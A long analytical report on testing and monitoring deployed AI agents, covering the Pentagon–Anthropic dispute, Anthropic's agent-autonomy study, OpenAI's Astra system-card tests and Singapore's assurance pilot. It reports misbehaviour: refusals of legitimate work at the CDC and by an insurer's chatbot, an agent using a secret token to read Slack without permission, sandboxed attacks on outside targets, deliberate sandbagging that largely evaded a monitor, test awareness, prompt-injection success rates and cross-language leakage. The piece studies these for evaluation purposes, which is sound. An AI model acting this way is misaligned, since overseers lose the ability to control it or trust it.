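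The evidence is better for Iran than for Venezuela. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations. Stanley is a named official who should know, although the words about Iran are Bloomberg's paraphrase. CBS News also reported the use, according to Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026).

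The Washington Post's unnamed sources went further, describing Maven, with Claude embedded in it, as providing real-time targeting and ranking targets, according to McNamee in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But Reuters could not immediately determine whether the military had used Maven in the strikes. So Claude probably supported the campaign, but the public does not know what it contributed to any particular strike.

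The best official evidence on Venezuela is a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, describes press reports linking this to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. Reuters couldn't determine whether Maven played a part in that raid either. Michael's complaint is decent evidence that a contractor used Claude in some sensitive operation, but the link to the Maduro raid comes from the press reports.

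### What Anthropic can see and do after deployment

In April 2026 Anthropic told the appeals court in a 96-page filing that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company also claimed to have no visibility into the deployed model, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", and pointed out that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

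According to Judge Lin's ruling, a deployed Claude model is static, so it doesn't learn from use or get worse over time. Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or read the Pentagon's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one, which replaces the old one completely. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

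This evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting itself as powerless, and neither side's lawyers were inspecting the machines. It still seems reasonable to believe it, because the government had just as strong an interest in disproving it and did not do so. Lin wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

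An agent can change even when its model stays the same, because new intelligence arrives every day and a contractor can rewrite a prompt or add a data source. Any of these changes can introduce errors, as McKinsey found with Lilli.

### The disputed limits and the government's case

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

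In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". It gave up most of them but kept these two. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance violates Americans' rights and is possible in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the military runs operations.

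The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI in either way but that suppliers had to allow all lawful purposes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). So the two sides may have disagreed more about who gets to decide how the military uses Claude than about how it should be used.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so on 3 March under two laws.

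Michael gave most of the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits in a December meeting, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to use them.

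A military would understandably object to that, because a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a company may decline the government's business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for those who depend on it.

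But the policy was only a term in a contract. If a commander had ignored it, Claude would have kept working, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have known. The training is a more serious concern, because a model can refuse a task by itself. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the incident shows that a developer's safeguards can interfere with legitimate work.

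### The rulings

On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one of the two designations. The law behind it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do this. She concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the government's record contained no discussion of the Pentagon's ability to test each model before deployment, or of why such tests would miss hidden biases.

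The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the supplier's motives don't matter. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would train in more.

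He answered the point about the kill switch by saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It needs new versions, in other words, and Anthropic shapes each of them. That is a fair answer to Anthropic's filing, because having no access to the current model doesn't limit what the company puts in the next one. But the argument would apply to any developer, and the Pentagon can test each new version before accepting it. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could cover any supplier that updates its software. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, which would exclude a company that openly enforces its contract.

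On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the exclusion remained in force.

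### Taking Claude out

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. They seem to have missed the deadline by a few weeks. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago".

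Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the military had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). On 20 November, a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. He replied that it did not for "war activities" or supply-chain work (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*), which leaves open whether it used Claude for anything else.

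Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. These reactions are better evidence of how pleasant the models are to use than of whether their summaries are right, since a summary that omits an awkward caveat is quicker to read.

The replacements also need their own tests, because workflows written for Claude may behave differently with another model. Michael now wants several models because he thinks relying on one was a mistake. This is sensible, but a platform with three models and 20 workflows has 60 pairings to test, compared with 20 for one model.

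### What Anthropic could not check

Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", and a company can enforce a contract only if it finds out about a breach. If a military office had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would not have seen the prompts or the answers. It would have had to hear about it from a contractor, a whistle-blower or a journalist. In its February statement the company wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, the two limits had not affected a single government mission, but it had little way of knowing more than its customers chose to tell it.

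Asking questions turned out to be risky for Anthropic. One of its executives had commented to a software vendor on Claude's use in the operation that the press linked to Venezuela. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the law or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons, and wrote that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Other developers will probably hesitate to ask a contractor how well their model is working, although they have few other ways to find out.

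Anthropic's evidence was that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. This is weak evidence because an analyst who receives a wrong but fluent summary may never notice the mistake, and so never report it. Users do notice refusals, which stop their work, and Anthropic did hear about Claude's refusals at the disease agency.

The same problem could limit a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, because a developer can't report an incident that nobody has told it about. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions the bill.

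### The military's own tests

The Pentagon is arguably the right organisation to do the checking, because it holds the classified documents, employs analysts who can recognise a wrong answer, and bears the consequences when its soldiers act on one. Anthropic could not have built a realistic test of Maven without those documents.

According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise any of this testing, and only responds to feedback and requests.

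This account describes tests of each new model, but an agent can also go wrong when only its prompts or data have changed. The account gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how often Claude matched the human answers or what score the Pentagon considers good enough.

Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received authorisation for the government's most sensitive unclassified work. Such security approvals are about whether a supplier can protect information, so a model could pass all of them and still write bad summaries.

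The Pentagon also has good reasons to keep its results secret. If it published a finding that Maven tends to miss launchers parked under bridges, adversaries would start parking them there. Even a general error rate might help an enemy decide how much effort to put into decoys.

But this is only an argument against publishing the results, and the Pentagon could still share them privately. Anthropic's clearance already let it support classified projects, so in principle its cleared staff could have examined a sample of Claude's failures in Maven. They might have learned whether the model or Palantir's workflow was at fault, which is hard for either company to work out alone. The Pentagon could also give the job to cleared reviewers who work for neither the suppliers nor the office that wants the system.

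## What a developer can see and test of its customers' agents

Anthropic can see much more of what Claude does for ordinary commercial customers than it could on the Pentagon's classified networks. When a customer's agent uses Claude through the public API (the interface that lets outside software call the model), it sends Anthropic the customer's instructions and the conversation so far with each request. But Anthropic can't see what the customer does with the answer, or tell whether several requests belong to the same job.

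### A sample of nearly a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 random tool calls (single requests by the model to use a tool) from public API traffic. The researchers studied each call separately because they had no reliable way to link calls into sessions. For example, a shop's agent might make three calls to read an order, check the stock and email the customer. Claude may receive a record of the earlier steps with the third call, but the researchers could not reliably follow the agent from one call to the next.

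For privacy reasons, they also did not read the calls. They had Claude classify each call from its context and score it from 1 to 10 on how much harm the action could do and how independently the agent was working. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and the remaining 270,000 or so showed no sign of a person. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

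The share for software engineering probably overstates the proportion of agents that write code. An agent that edits files 200 times to finish one job has 200 chances of entering the sample, while an agent that looks up one patient's record has one. The study therefore shows how much agents do for each purpose better than it shows how many organisations use them for it.

Most actions scored low for risk. The groups with the highest averages included planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0), moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8), and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic treats these scores as relative because it didn't give Claude a strict definition of each level.

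### Why the picture is blurred

The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words even if that person isn't directing the agent, for instance when the agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

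The true figure could in principle be above 73%, because an employee might review an agent's work later in another program, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, but the errors it found suggest that the true figure is lower.

The average also hides a difference between easy and hard jobs. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This makes sense, because few people want to approve hundreds of small steps, but it means people were least often involved in the jobs that are probably hardest to check.

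A larger sample wouldn't solve these problems. With nearly a million calls, chance already has very little effect on the percentages, and if Claude misreads a certain kind of conversation, adding more calls won't correct the error.

Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions had real consequences. One group of calls, in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. The researchers couldn't determine whether anyone executed the trades, so some ordinary-looking orders may have moved real money. They believe many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests, so the groups that look riskiest may be less dangerous than they appear.

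For agents built on private documents, the study's biggest limitation is probably that it misses rare uses, because the researchers' system excluded any group with too few calls or customers. Suppose a bank used Claude to translate a programming language that nobody else has. Its calls would either disappear from the results or end up in a broad group such as code editing. Either way, the results wouldn't show an ability that existed only because of the bank's files. This is hard to fix because a rule that hides unusual customers also helps protect their secrets.

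Anthropic can see much more in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can link requests and follow a job from start to finish. It found that new users let Claude act without asking for approval at each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to supervise it differently rather than not at all. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

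Anthropic's limited view of agents on the API is therefore partly a technical problem, which it could reduce. For example, a customer could attach the same job number to every request in a task. But Anthropic would still need to know what a correct result looks like. It can partly check software by running the code, but it notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

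### What OpenAI tested before release

Monitoring can find problems only once customers are using a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several pre-release tests that resemble office work. In one set, the model used email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an outcome that nobody had asked for. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", written instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

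| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. Astra is clearly the safer of the two in these tests. But Sol's results show that safety can depend heavily on a page of instructions, which a deployer building its own harness might forget to include.

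Another test shows that small changes in wording can matter for Astra too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave Astra very difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded internet access more explicitly. Other models simulated everything Astra touched, so it did no real harm. It also often considered that its surroundings might be fake, which makes the 12% rate a doubtful forecast of real behaviour. Still, the drop is a good reason for deployers to spell out what an agent may not do.

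Deployers also need to know whether someone can hijack an agent through the documents it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. OpenAI's automated tests found that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a task would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two results are compatible because an attacker with repeated attempts needs only one success. A company whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers should probably pay more attention to Gray Swan's figure.

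According to Anthropic, companies test how well their agents resist prompt injections, but each uses its own methods and nobody independently verifies the results. Gray Swan's work suggests this is slightly too pessimistic, at least for OpenAI. It is still difficult to compare developers because they don't all use the same standard test.

#### Unpublished protocols and OpenAI's own files

Some tests used material that the model could not have found online. For one called TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then introduced mistakes, described the resulting failed experiments, and asked three questions per protocol about what had gone wrong. Astra answered 48.4% of the 156 questions correctly, compared with an 80th percentile score of 36.4% among a group of 12 experts.

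This is good evidence that Astra can reason about a procedure it has never seen. But the task was much easier than using a company's archive, because the scientists had already chosen the relevant protocol and knew it contained a mistake. A laboratory's agent would have to find the right protocol among many versions and notice the mistake without being prompted.

OpenAI came closer to testing Astra on a real company's private files by using its own. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and replayed the last step of each with Astra and with Sol. The method worked as follows:

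1. OpenAI selected past tasks for which it could recover the conversation and the state of the files.
2. It kept the conversation as it was up to the last turn, then had each model produce a new final turn in the Codex harness.
3. Another language model simulated the responses of any tools, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files.
4. A monitor looked for misbehaviour in the new turn and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

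OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a model the original and replayed versions of a task and asking which was real. The model picked the replay 42.6% of the time for Astra. A result of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, though nobody had clearly allowed it to. A test without a real company's mix of services and permissions might never have given Astra the chance to do this.

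Replaying real work also seems to make a model less likely to identify a task as a possible test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 50.6% of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. The comparison is rough because the tasks and methods differed. Apollo warned that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not strong evidence either way, partly because the model so often identified them as possible tests.

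OpenAI says the replay is more useful for predicting how Astra will behave inside OpenAI than for measuring its safety elsewhere. This seems right, because OpenAI's employees are unusually experienced with AI agents, and most hospitals' and law firms' files don't look like a software company's. Another limitation is that the monitor checked for misconduct, so an agent could make an honest mistake without triggering a flag.

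### Whether a safety margin can stand in for the missing documents

Developers can't test every customer's configuration, so they try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, and leave a margin for anything they missed. If the margin is large enough, it should cover any gains from better tools or documents that a deployer adds later.

For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. Astra answered 63.3% correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But the model had refused many of the questions, so OpenAI recalculated the score with every refusal counted as correct. The result was 90.0%, and OpenAI treated the warning level as exceeded. Partly for this reason, OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that the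 model might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

The argument for margins is strong at this level. Once OpenAI assumes that the model can help a novice, it has already decided that the model needs safeguards, and a deployer's manual doesn't change that. But the safeguards may still fail when there are documents in the context, as they often did in the experiments with smaller and older models.

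The margin is less convincing for the next level up, "Critical", which includes helping an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra stayed below OpenAI's warning levels on all four tests. These mostly involve predicting biological measurements, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. A specialist laboratory might have years of unpublished measurements that would help with such predictions, and the testers didn't have them. It's unclear how much they would raise the model's scores. OpenAI describes its results in general as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because different prompts, software or further training could reveal more.

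It is also hard to know how large a margin should be. A margin of 30 percentage points would have covered the average gain in every field of SkillsBench, the test of written procedures, but not the much larger gain on its intrusion-detection task. Developers could estimate the margin better by running their most important tests with and without the best specialist documents they could obtain, and publishing the difference.

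Anthropic uses another shortcut, relying partly on its assessment of a different model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly and found no new concerning properties of this kind. What a developer has learned from a more capable model is useful, but documents can change which models perform better, as they did in SkillsBench. A model that is weaker overall could therefore be the stronger one in a particular company's configuration.

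Deployers also need to check which safeguards were active when a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test result for Mythos may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks Fable will carry out, even though the two have the same weights.

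These margins aren't meant to cover everyday mistakes. OpenAI can assume the worst about a model's knowledge of biology and add safeguards, but it can't add a safeguard against misreading one bank's rules on interest. A bank can use the developer's tests to rule out models that leak data or ignore restrictions. It has to test an agent on its own accounts to find out how often the agent gets the interest wrong.

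### When the developer sees less, or nothing

OpenAI now runs an automated check for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's version of Astra uses tools, and says the computing cost is significant. The check could catch an agent that disables a security control or copies files to an unapproved service, but might miss one that gives a bank's customer the wrong figure.

OpenAI also found weaknesses in its own monitoring. When it told Astra to do badly on a set of programming tasks and hide it, the first layer of the monitoring system caught only 2.1% of cases. A lack of flags therefore doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, although the test doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to.

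Outsiders may have less information about an agent's reasoning than OpenAI does. AISI received summaries of Astra's reasoning through the interface that customers use, and found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. If the same happens in ordinary use, a deployer trying to work out why its agent made a mistake might have only a list of the agent's actions.

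What a developer can see also depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. If a bank's contract requires the developer to delete each request as soon as the model has answered it, an automated monitor could still check requests as they passed through, but researchers couldn't study a sample later. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer sees only what that company passes on. A bank has good reasons to want either arrangement, since both reduce the number of people who could read its files. It should then ask who, if anyone, is monitoring the agent, rather than assume the developer is.

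The developer sees nothing when a deployer downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and runs it in-house. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers of such models often have no practical way to detect misuse or respond to it. The deployer therefore depends heavily on the model's documentation, usually a short description called a model card.

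Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had a card with safety information, and only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The researchers searched the cards for safety-related words, so the 376 probably include many that mention a risk without reporting a test. They found that safety sections often give general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, but don't explain how anyone tested the model or when it failed.

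A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words its card contained. Who developed the model mattered much more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain more of these words than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so a deployer could easily miss it.

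Many developers also train open models partly on other models' output, and they rarely disclose this in a standard way. Chae and colleagues argue that deployers therefore can't tell where a model's habits of refusing or complying came from. A hospital might choose a model for its developer's good reputation on safety, without knowing that much of the model's behaviour came from another company's model.

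In-house use does have advantages for testing. The deployer can keep a complete record of what the model received and wrote, including any reasoning, and the model stays the same until the deployer replaces it. The deployer can also invite outside testers without asking the developer's permission, which RAG-Safety-Bench would have needed to test commercial models. A hospital could use its records to replay past tasks on a new model before switching, much as OpenAI did with Codex. It would need software to reconstruct the old files and clinicians with time to read the results.

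## Testing the finished application: Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Few hospitals or banks have staff who know how to evaluate a language model's answers, so deployers may need outside help to test their agents. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, the findings came out on 29 May.

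The AI Verify Foundation's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems*, sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to be live or about to go live. The tester had to come from a different organisation and test the application as well as the model inside it.

Twelve of the applications were for employees and five for outsiders, such as customers or airport visitors. The applications covered ten industries, and 12 had a person in the loop. Thirteen used retrieval, but only three used a model to direct an agent's workflow, so the pilot is better evidence about assistants that read documents than about agents that act. Five of the 17 deployers were software companies whose products were intended for other businesses.

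### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, uses a fine-tuned version of Claude to read reports on colonoscopies and the tissue removed during them. The application summarises the findings and recommends follow-up in line with an American guideline. The guideline is public, but the patients' reports are private and full of abbreviations. If the model misses a polyp, the patient might wait too long for the next examination.

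AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains that the hospital wanted to expand the application without having people check every summary, so it needed an automatic test it could trust. It had been using a popular open-source score for summaries, but a score of this kind may give every fact equal weight. A summary with nine out of ten facts right would then score well even if the wrong one was the number of polyps.

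SoftServe, the testing firm, checked the facts and the recommendation separately:

1. The hospital changed the application's prompt so that it listed eight key facts in a fixed format as well as giving a recommendation.
2. Specialists supplied the correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports.
3. SoftServe's scripts compared the application's facts and recommendation with the specialists' answers.
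4. SoftServe also wrote the guideline as a program, which worked out what recommendation should follow from the facts the application had listed.

This makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the application misapplied the guideline. If the facts are wrong, it misread the reports.

The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. For example, a patient might have one large polyp and several small ones, and either finding would justify an early repeat. If the summary got the large polyp's size wrong, the recommended date would still be right, but the same mistake could harm a patient who had only the large polyp. A test of the final recommendations alone would have missed such mistakes.

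SoftServe's program also didn't cover some unusual cases, so some disagreements may have been the tester's fault. And the prompt SoftServe tested differed slightly from the one the hospital had been using. A model may read more carefully when it has to fill in eight separate fields than when it writes a paragraph, so the hospital should probably keep the new format or test the old one too.

The scores are confidential, and 100 reports would give only a rough estimate. If the application got 95 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. SoftServe acknowledged that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports and suggested that a future test might need 1,000.

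The case study recommends showing the source sentence for each fact, giving the model more examples of abbreviations, and rejecting facts extracted with low confidence. It also reports that extracting one fact at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. That comparison isn't fair, because the facts extracted one at a time belonged to the answer key. The case study doesn't report a second round of testing, so we don't know whether any of these changes would help.

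### A manufacturer's product specifications

An unnamed manufacturer of complex components built a chatbot to help its employees find product specifications and troubleshooting steps. The company further trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in Chinese and English and connected it to internal documents through retrieval. It wanted accurate answers and worried that the chatbot would reveal trade secrets.

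AI Verify Foundation's *Multilingual Internal Knowledge Bot* (2025) describes how Vulcan, a security-testing platform, used an AI agent to write attacks based on the bot's system prompt. Vulcan ran more than 1,600 test cases, split between English and Chinese, with about 40 for each type of threat in each language. Another language model marked most of the replies. The manufacturer's bilingual product specialists and people from Vulcan marked the replies to questions on technical terms.

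The attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese as in English. In one case, the bot refused a request for confidential sales rates in English and then answered the same request in Chinese. The case study doesn't give the success rates, so "nearly twice" could mean 2% against 1% or 60% against 30%. The marking also depended on whether the reply served the attacker's purpose, so a bot that made up a sales rate could fail the test without leaking anything.

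Retrieval made the bot's answers more relevant and accurate but also gave it more information it could leak. Vulcan advised the company to mask highly confidential information before indexing it, and to check whether the employee has permission to see each document. These measures are probably safer than relying on the model to refuse, especially when its refusals work less well in one language.

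Vulcan also sent so many test questions that the manufacturer's defences wrongly flagged it as an attacker, which shut down the connection to the bot for a while.

### An investment assistant for banks

Unique, a company with more than 40 customers in finance, sells an assistant that helps bankers search for stocks, read fact sheets and write to clients. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) describes how QuantPi, a German testing firm, tested the assistant's search separately from its answers.

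The search returned ten passages for each question. One of QuantPi's measures, mean reciprocal rank, shows how near the top the first relevant passage appears. A question scores 1 if that passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The measure is the average of these scores over all the questions. If the first relevant passages for three questions came first, second and fourth, the result would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

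QuantPi found it more useful to measure the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the best passage. This measure allows for slight differences in wording but ignores word order, so a passage reporting that a bank had changed its rating from "buy" to "sell" would score the same as one reporting a change from "sell" to "buy".

QuantPi measured how similar the answers were in meaning to the correct ones, and how many of their claims came from the retrieved passages, which it called faithfulness. An answer can be perfectly faithful and still wrong, for instance if the search finds last year's fact sheet, so a bank needs to test the search as well.

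QuantPi had about 100 real, anonymised samples and made another 100 by altering them, for example by adding typos. The results had low statistical significance. The two companies also found it hard to interpret a score such as 0.4 without a similar application to compare it with. They could have got a comparison by running the same questions without the documents.

They left several tests for later, including whether the assistant still works after ten messages and what happens when a different general model replaces the current one. Even a larger test wouldn't have covered all of Unique's customers, because each bank can connect its own documents.

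### Writing the questions and marking the answers

Standard benchmarks were little help with the risks that deployers cared about most. Testers used them for five of the 17 applications, mainly to look for general problems such as toxic content or insecure code, and not to check whether answers from a company's own files were right. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a health chatbot, also concludes that fixed test sets don't capture how varied real applications are.

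Thirteen of the 17 pairings had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Realistic examples often require specialist knowledge. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) reports that PwC found this when it tested an email generator for wealth managers at Standard Chartered.

A language model can write the test questions when the source document is available. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes a test of an insurer's chatbot that relied on a public document of about 200 pages. The tester, Verify AI, split the document into pieces and had a model write questions about each one. It used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the document and 50,000 attacks, for less than £1,000 in model fees. The same method would work on private documents. Its main weakness is that a question based on one passage may not test whether the application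 can combine information from several.

Many of the chatbot's apparent errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions. The insurer would need to loosen its safeguards to fix those, whereas better documents might fix a wrong answer. An overall accuracy score would not have shown the difference.

Language models also marked the answers for 13 or 14 of the applications (the main report's text and table give different numbers). Human marking is too slow for thousands of answers, but an automated judge needs precise criteria. For example, a test of faithfulness could require that the documents support every claim, or only that they don't contradict any. If an investment assistant writes that a fund has low fees and the fact sheet doesn't mention fees, the answer fails the first version and passes the second.

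Most testers compared at least some of the judge's marks with human marks. The ChemCrow experiment shows why this is necessary: GPT-4 rated fluent but wrong chemistry highly. In the main report, PwC's Leigh Bates warns that a judge may also be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application, but says PwC hasn't seen this in its own assessments so far.

Most testers used only a few hundred cases, too few to find rare failures. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, writes in the report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000, the number of independent prompts n at which the chance of seeing no failure, 0.9999^n, falls to 0.01%. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%. The higher figure strengthens his argument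 that testers should look for likely weak points instead of asking questions at random.

### How close the tests came to real use

The rule that testers had to test the application itself could be hard to follow. PwC tested a chatbot that UOB, a Singaporean bank, uses to answer questions about companies' public reports. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the bank couldn't share its actual prompts or questions and was concerned that heavy testing would slow down other systems. PwC therefore used substitute prompts on a separate copy of the chatbot, with reports from ten companies. The two firms spent about 600 hours on the work, but according to the case study, the results are only a proxy for the live chatbot's performance.

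Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn from the pilot. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it means that outsiders can't tell from the pilot how many of the applications worked well, or how reliable such applications are in general. The published lessons are mostly about how to test, which is useful to other deployers planning a test.

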